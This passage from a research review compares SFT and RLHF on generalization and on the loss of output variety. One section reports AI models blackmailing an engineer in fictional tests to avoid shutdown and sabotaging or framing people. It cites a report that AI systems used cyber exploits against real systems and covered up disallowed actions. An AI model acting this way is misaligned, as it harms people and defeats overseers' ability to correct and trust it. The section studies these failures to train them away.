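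Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, left the examples alone and changed the loss. SFT learns from the gradient of log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the next token (a word or part of a word) in the example. By ordinary calculus,

∇ log p = (1/p) · ∇p

The factor 1/p is 100 for a token to which the model gave a probability of 0.01, but only 2 for a token at 0.5. Very unlikely tokens can therefore dominate training. Their method, Dynamic Fine-Tuning, multiplies each token's loss by p, which cancels the factor and requires changing only one line of code. It outperformed standard SFT on several difficult benchmarks, including mathematics and programming. As in the forgetting experiments, SFT does better when it doesn't push the model toward answers it would almost never give.

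By 2026 the debate had shifted to when each method does well. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) accepts that RL has an advantage in models that handle images and text, but tries to close the gap by filtering the SFT data. It also cites earlier findings that small models can reason better after SFT on a stronger model's answers than after RL. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) argues that the experiments behind the slogan "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes" differ too much to support a general rule. For example, Chu and colleagues used training examples without long written reasoning, and some other studies trained only briefly. The paper also distinguishes keeping old abilities from gaining new ones, and warns that many comparisons start from instruction-tuned models, which makes the effects hard to separate. Both points apply to the work of Shenfeld and colleagues,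 who started from an instruction-tuned language model and whose main finding is about keeping old abilities.

The evidence supports the modest claim that RL generalizes better than SFT when trained on a narrow set of uniform examples, without anyone having to design the examples well. Varied prompts, worked reasoning or a gentler loss can remove much of SFT's disadvantage. Similarly, in Procgen, adding levels helped more than adding data from the same levels.

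None of this settles whether RLHF generalizes better, because the card game, the navigation task, the forgetting experiments and the Sokoban puzzles all had answers that a program could check. A program that checks arithmetic is as reliable on new problems as on old ones. A reward model is trained on a limited set of human comparisons and may score unfamiliar kinds of answers incorrectly, in which case more RL would make the language model better at producing the wrong answers. The reward model still worked well in Kirk and colleagues' news test, but it might not on a larger shift.

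### Skills and values in new situations

A model can do well on new tasks without keeping its intended values in new situations. A high score for following multi-step instructions is little evidence of whether a model would cheat given the chance. A model that keeps its skills but loses its restraint in a new setting is also more dangerous than one that loses both.

Anthropic ran into this problem with its Claude 4 models. In fictional tests, when a model working as an agent learned that its operators planned to shut it down, it sometimes blackmailed an engineer to prevent this. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) traced the behavior mainly to a gap in training. Nearly all of the training meant to make Claude helpful, honest and harmless had been RLHF on ordinary chats without tools. That had been enough for a chatbot, but the good behavior didn't fully carry over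 to an agent that could read email and act on it. RLHF's strength on unfamiliar requests did not protect against the shift from chatting to acting as an agent.

Across tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22 percent of the time. Supervised fine-tuning on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations reduced this only to 15 percent. The researchers then generated new examples with extra instructions that led the assistant to reason about its values, and removed those instructions before training. Training on these examples reduced misbehavior to about 3 percent, and to about 1 percent with nearly three times as much data.

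But training on cases like the blackmail test did not reduce misbehavior in separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations. A developer who looked only at the blackmail test would therefore have thought the problem solved. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such cases, almost never blackmailed anyone. In situations far from its training, however, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. The two models differ in other ways, so the controlled experiments are better evidence.

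A less obvious dataset, in which the user rather than the AI faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice, worked better. It reduced misbehavior on the test as much as the large set of dilemmas did, with one twenty-eighth of the data, and the resulting model did better in the audits. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. In the full procedure, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should behave and why. Without that step, misbehavior stayed at 19 percent.

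In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories of AIs behaving well lowered the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. The benefit of the documents lasted through later RL. Kutasov and colleagues also made the RL training more varied by adding descriptions of tools the model never needed to chat-based tasks and varying the background instructions more. With these changes, the model improved faster on the dilemmas, although none of the tasks resembled them.

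Most of the experiments that compared sets of examples used SFT, but the team reports similar effects from using the same prompts in RL. For this problem, the content of the training data seems to have mattered more than the choice between SFT and RL. The team doesn't claim that its approach would stop a model from learning to exploit flawed rewards, and it can't rule out harmful behavior in situations its tests miss.

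Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude and other AI systems had used cyber exploits against real people and systems and had tried to cover up disallowed actions. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, now wants to help explain such behavior and anticipate how training will affect a model's alignment. Reading a model's written reasoning may become a less reliable check, because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down.

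## Whether RLHF must reduce the variety of outputs

In the summarization experiments of Kirk and colleagues, the RLHF model gave better answers than the SFT model, but its outputs were much less varied. That is a drawback in story writing and in safety testing, where one model writes prompts that might make another misbehave. It also matters when a model drafts many candidate solutions and a checker keeps the best, because duplicate drafts add no new candidates. Kirk and colleagues suggest that SFT may be the better choice for such uses. Researchers disagree about whether RLHF has to reduce variety, and some doubt that it is the main cause.

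### The origin of the hypothesis

In *Mysteries of mode collapse*, published in November 2022, a researcher who writes as janus blamed RLHF for mode collapse, in which a model puts nearly all its probability on a few outputs. When janus asked OpenAI's text-davinci-002 whether bugs are real, it almost always replied that there was no one answer. When asked for a random number between 0 and 100, it very often chose 97, while the original model, davinci, spread its choices fairly evenly. Raising the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, made the text incoherent before it made it varied.

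But OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF, and janus later added a prominent correction. According to OpenAI's account in a comment on *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, the model learned by SFT from human demonstrations and from model answers that raters had scored 7 out of 7. OpenAI did use RLHF for its successor, text-davinci-003. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* then reported more collapse in text-davinci-002 than in RLHF models. RLHF could still have contributed indirectly, because the top-rated answers came from a mix of earlier models. If some of those were RLHF models, text-davinci-002 may have picked up their habits through SFT. Separating the effects of SFT and RLHF required training both kinds of model on known data.

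### How the RLHF paper measured variety

Kirk and colleagues drew 16 answers to each of 500 inputs at temperature 1, which leaves the model's own probabilities unchanged. They scored each set of answers in three ways:

- The word-sequence score counts distinct sequences of one to five words, with a correction for length.
- The embedding score uses a network that turns each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar lists. Diversity is 1 minus the average similarity between pairs. If three answers have pairwise similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the average is 0.8 and the diversity is 0.2.
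- The logic score uses a model that judges whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. Contradictions raise the score and implications lower it.

The team measured per-input diversity by averaging these scores over the 500 inputs. They measured across-input diversity by taking one answer to each input and scoring those 500 answers as a single set. A model that always summarizes a given post in the same words, but summarizes different posts very differently, has low per-input and high across-input diversity.

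In summarization, RLHF had far lower per-input diversity than SFT on the word-sequence and embedding scores, but only slightly lower across-input diversity. The logic score did not differ meaningfully for either kind of diversity. On the first two scores, best-of-16 sampling had about as much across-input diversity as SFT, or more. It uses the same reward model as RLHF, so the reward model alone can't explain why RLHF's across-input diversity was lower.

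The paper shows these LLaMA results only as charts, but it prints scores for the OPT models. For the largest, they are:

| Score | RLHF, per-input | SFT, per-input | RLHF, across-input | SFT, across-input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sequences | 0.07 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Embeddings | 0.06 | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Logic | −1.54 | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

Sixteen identical answers would get a word-sequence score of roughly 1/16, or 0.06, so this RLHF model was writing nearly the same summary every time. Its logic score also fell sharply, unlike in the LLaMA experiment. It lost no diversity across inputs, but the smallest OPT model did, with an embedding score of 0.63 compared with 0.73 for SFT. The evidence that RLHF reduces variety among answers to the same prompt is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it reduces variety among answers to different prompts.

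The instruction-following models showed no meaningful differences. Kirk and colleagues suspect this is because their measures suit short texts, and they note that RLHF's longer answers can distort the scores. The SFT model may also have mattered, because it was trained on answers from text-davinci-003, itself an RLHF model, and could have inherited any lack of variety in them.

### What perfect training would produce

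GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the usual objective leads to a loss of variety even when training works perfectly. RLHF maximizes the average reward-model score minus the KL penalty, and a little algebra turns this into

E[RM(x, y)] − β · KL( π ‖ π_SFT ) = β · log Z − β · KL( π ‖ π\* )

where π\*(y|x) = π_SFT(y|x) · exp( RM(x, y)/β ) / Z

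Z is the constant that makes the probabilities in π\* add up to 1. Only the last term depends on π, the model being trained, and this penalty is zero when π equals π\*. The exact optimum is therefore the SFT model's probability for each answer, multiplied by exp(reward/β) and rescaled.

At β = 0.05, the value in the RLHF paper, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies an answer's odds against another answer by e², or about 7.4. If the SFT model is equally likely to write any of ten summaries whose rewards are spaced 0.1 apart, the probability of the highest-reward summary rises from 10 percent to 86 percent at the optimum. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that many developers set β at 0.001, where the same advantage multiplies the odds by more than 10⁴³.

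If two answers get the same reward, their relative odds stay the same as in the starting model, whatever β is. In mathematics, training usually gives every correct solution a reward of 1, so an unusual proof stays as rare relative to the standard one as it was before.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula. Because exp(reward/β) is never zero, every answer the starting model could give keeps some probability, so the KL penalty prevents collapse. That is correct if collapse means that answers disappear entirely, but a user who draws 16 answers will almost certainly not see the alternatives if their probability is 1 in 10⁴³. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) more usefully describes the penalty as counteracting the collapse caused by maximizing average reward, and as needing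 careful tuning to do so.

### The puzzle of the KL penalty

Kirk and colleagues tried β values of 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1.0 and found that higher penalties lowered per-input diversity and made the summaries worse. By the formula alone, a larger β would restore variety. In the example of the ten summaries, raising β to 1 would leave the best one with only 15 percent of the probability.

The exact optimum can't explain this, since a larger β moves it closer to the SFT model, where training began. But PPO may not reach the optimum. It uses a limited number of sampled answers to estimate how to change the model, and something in that process, which the paper doesn't identify, apparently reduced variety by itself.

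An experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues also produced a result that the objective doesn't explain. They trained a three-billion-parameter model to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. By their formula, the ratio of 1s to 2s should have stayed as it was in the original model. In all but one of the ordinary runs, the model instead settled on a single answer. Usually this was 1, which the original model already favored. Settling on 2 reverses the original odds, which the exact optimum never does. The objective explains well why variety falls when β is small and rewards differ, but it doesn't account for everything that happens in training.

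### Raters who prefer familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, attribute the loss of variety to the preference data instead. They found that raters in preference datasets systematically favor familiar text, a tendency they call typicality bias. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), reviewing this work in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, note that the bias remains when the answers are equally correct. A reward model that predicted raters' choices perfectly would therefore have the same bias.

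The formula for the optimum shows how a slight bias in the reward could greatly reduce variety. Suppose the reward includes a familiarity bonus of 0.05 times the logarithm of the answer's probability under the SFT model. With β at 0.05, this bonus squares the probabilities before rescaling, so an answer that was ten times as likely as another becomes a hundred times as likely, even though it is no better.

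Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no training. They ask the model for a set of answers with their probabilities instead of a single answer. If this restores variety, the alternatives must still be in the model, but that doesn't show that raters suppressed them. Variety collapsed in the task of writing 1 or 2 even though it involved no raters. Typicality bias is therefore not necessary for collapse, though it may well make it worse in RLHF. It could also help explain the low variety of text-davinci-002, which learned from top-rated answers without RL.

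### Objectives that reward variety

If the usual objective is at fault, a different one should do better. The fix from GX-Chen and colleagues, called MARA, changes the reward of every answer y above a quality threshold to

RM(z) + β · ( log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y) )

Here π_ref is the starting model and z is the good answer with the highest probability under it. Rarer good answers get larger bonuses, and substituting this reward into the formula for π\* gives all good answers the same probability. With this reward, many runs on the task with two valid numbers produced 1s and 2s almost equally often.

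The effects on creative questions were smaller. A small chat model gave 4.01 distinct kinds of answer before training, 3.88 and 3.96 after two standard RL methods, and 4.14 and 4.62 after two versions of MARA. The standard errors were about 0.25, so on this measure the standard methods had caused no clear loss for MARA to reverse. Embedding diversity fell from 0.220 to about 0.19 with both the standard methods and MARA. The better version of MARA scored higher on a separate reward model, at 1.60 compared with 1.32 for the better standard method.

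Stronger evidence comes from DARLING, a Meta training method that Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*. The model writes eight answers to a prompt, and a classifier judges which ones say essentially the same thing. DARLING multiplies each answer's quality reward by a diversity score based on the share of the other answers that differ from it. An answer that matches three of the other seven has a diversity of 4/7, and a unique answer has a diversity of 1. Because of the multiplication, an unusual answer still earns little if its quality is low.

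The team trained two Llama models on 10,000 prompts from real chats, using a reward model to score quality. The comparison method, GRPO, is a standard form of RL that rewards only quality. AlpacaEval's win rate corrects for answer length.

| Model | Training | Distinct answers | AlpacaEval win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | Before RL | 5.28 | 31.9 |
| Llama 8B | GRPO | 2.08 | 48.7 |
| Llama 8B | DARLING | 5.49 | 55.2 |
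| Llama 70B | Before RL | 2.95 | 44.6 |
| Llama 70B | GRPO | 2.31 | 73.3 |
| Llama 70B | DARLING | 4.26 | 80.4 |

When asked four times where to shop for a leather wallet, the original 70B model answered "Amazon" each time. After training with DARLING, it suggested Fossil once, Coach once and Bellroy twice. The benchmark that counts distinct answers may overstate the gain in variety, because the classifier used in training learned from the same human annotations as the benchmark. The model was therefore trained on something close to what the benchmark measures. This concern doesn't apply to the gains in quality.

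These experiments also support the suspicion about measures in the RLHF paper. The share of distinct word sequences can stay high even when a model repeats the same answer in different words. When GRPO cut the 8B model's distinct answers from 5.28 to 2.08, the share of distinct four-word sequences fell only from 93.9 to 92.8 percent.

Researchers still disagree about which part of the objective to change. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fault the standard KL penalty and propose other measures of distance from the starting model. GX-Chen and colleagues think the type of KL matters less than its strength and the size of the rewards. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared several penalties in a small artificial task, where the objective can be calculated exactly instead of estimated from samples. Its new penalty,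 CoKL, preserved more of the different correct solutions than the usual penalties did at a similar level of correctness. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse* instead proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability, so that a common outcome earns less each time it appears.

Kirk and colleagues had expected both sides to be partly right. They suspected that beyond some limit, more variety lowers quality, but that current methods had not reached that limit. DARLING bears out the second suspicion, since a method already at the limit could not have been improved in both quality and variety at once. The first is plausible because when one answer is better than the rest, giving the others more often lowers average quality, though varying among equally good answers does not.

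### Variety among good answers

A fall in total variety may also be partly good. Suppose an SFT model writes 16 different answers, 4 of them good, and an RLHF model writes only 6, all good. Variety has dropped by more than half, but the user has more good answers to choose from. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026) warns for this reason that raw diversity is misleading when many outputs are poor. The scores in the RLHF paper don't take quality into account, so they don't show how much of the lost variety was worth having.

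Some of the variety lost in other experiments clearly consisted of good answers. In the task with two valid numbers, 1 and 2 were equally correct, but one of them still disappeared. Li, Zhou and colleagues describe a more practical case, in which RL on problems with checkable answers often raises the chance that a single attempt is right but lowers the chance that at least one of many attempts is right. The second figure could not fall if training removed only wrong answers. However, those experiments reward correctness rather than human preferences, and a story can't be checked against a correct answer. For ordinary RLHF, the share of lost variety that consists of bad answers probably depends a great deal on how good the SFT model was.

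### Sameness in finished models

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) drew attention to how similar different companies' models are. Its researchers asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. They reported that the answers formed two main clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver, and concluded that developers would have to change how they train models.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the exercise with 15 newer models. Rivers appeared in 80.5 percent of the answers and weavers in 13.6 percent. Sculptors, pickpockets and many rarer images also appeared. Three clustering methods all found more than two groups. Answers about time were among the least varied across the 12 topics they tried. They criticized the original paper's similarity threshold too, because 20 to 32 percent of pairs of answers that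 expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt exceeded it.

This changes the description of the problem more than it reduces the concern. An image that appears in four out of five answers is still very dominant, and the original paper's pairs exceeded the threshold two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. But neither paper has a matching set of human answers, and people may also favor the river image. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably raised measured diversity, which weakens the argument that only new training can help.

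Finished models have been through several kinds of training, so the similarity of their outputs can't be attributed to RLHF. Studies that compare the stages have found different results. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which SFT preserved diversity and direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from human comparisons without a separate reward model, reduced it. After DPO, for 40 to 79 percent of the questions in one benchmark, all the answers to a given question meant the same thing. Skobelev and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Karouzos and colleagues in which the largest loss of diversity came during SFT in some model families and during DPO in others.

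Skobelev and colleagues' experiments suggest that SFT can either increase or reduce variety. They divided how often two answers from a model match by how often two people's answers match. A ratio of 1 means human-like variety, and 2 means half as many effective choices. On three large opinion surveys, three of the four small models they tested started with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and enough SFT on real responses brought all four close to 1. On programming problems, where they compared the structure of the code, the starting ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, and SFT moved them toward 1 from both sides. A model at 0.74 is more varied than the people it imitates, so moving it closer to 1 reduced its variety.
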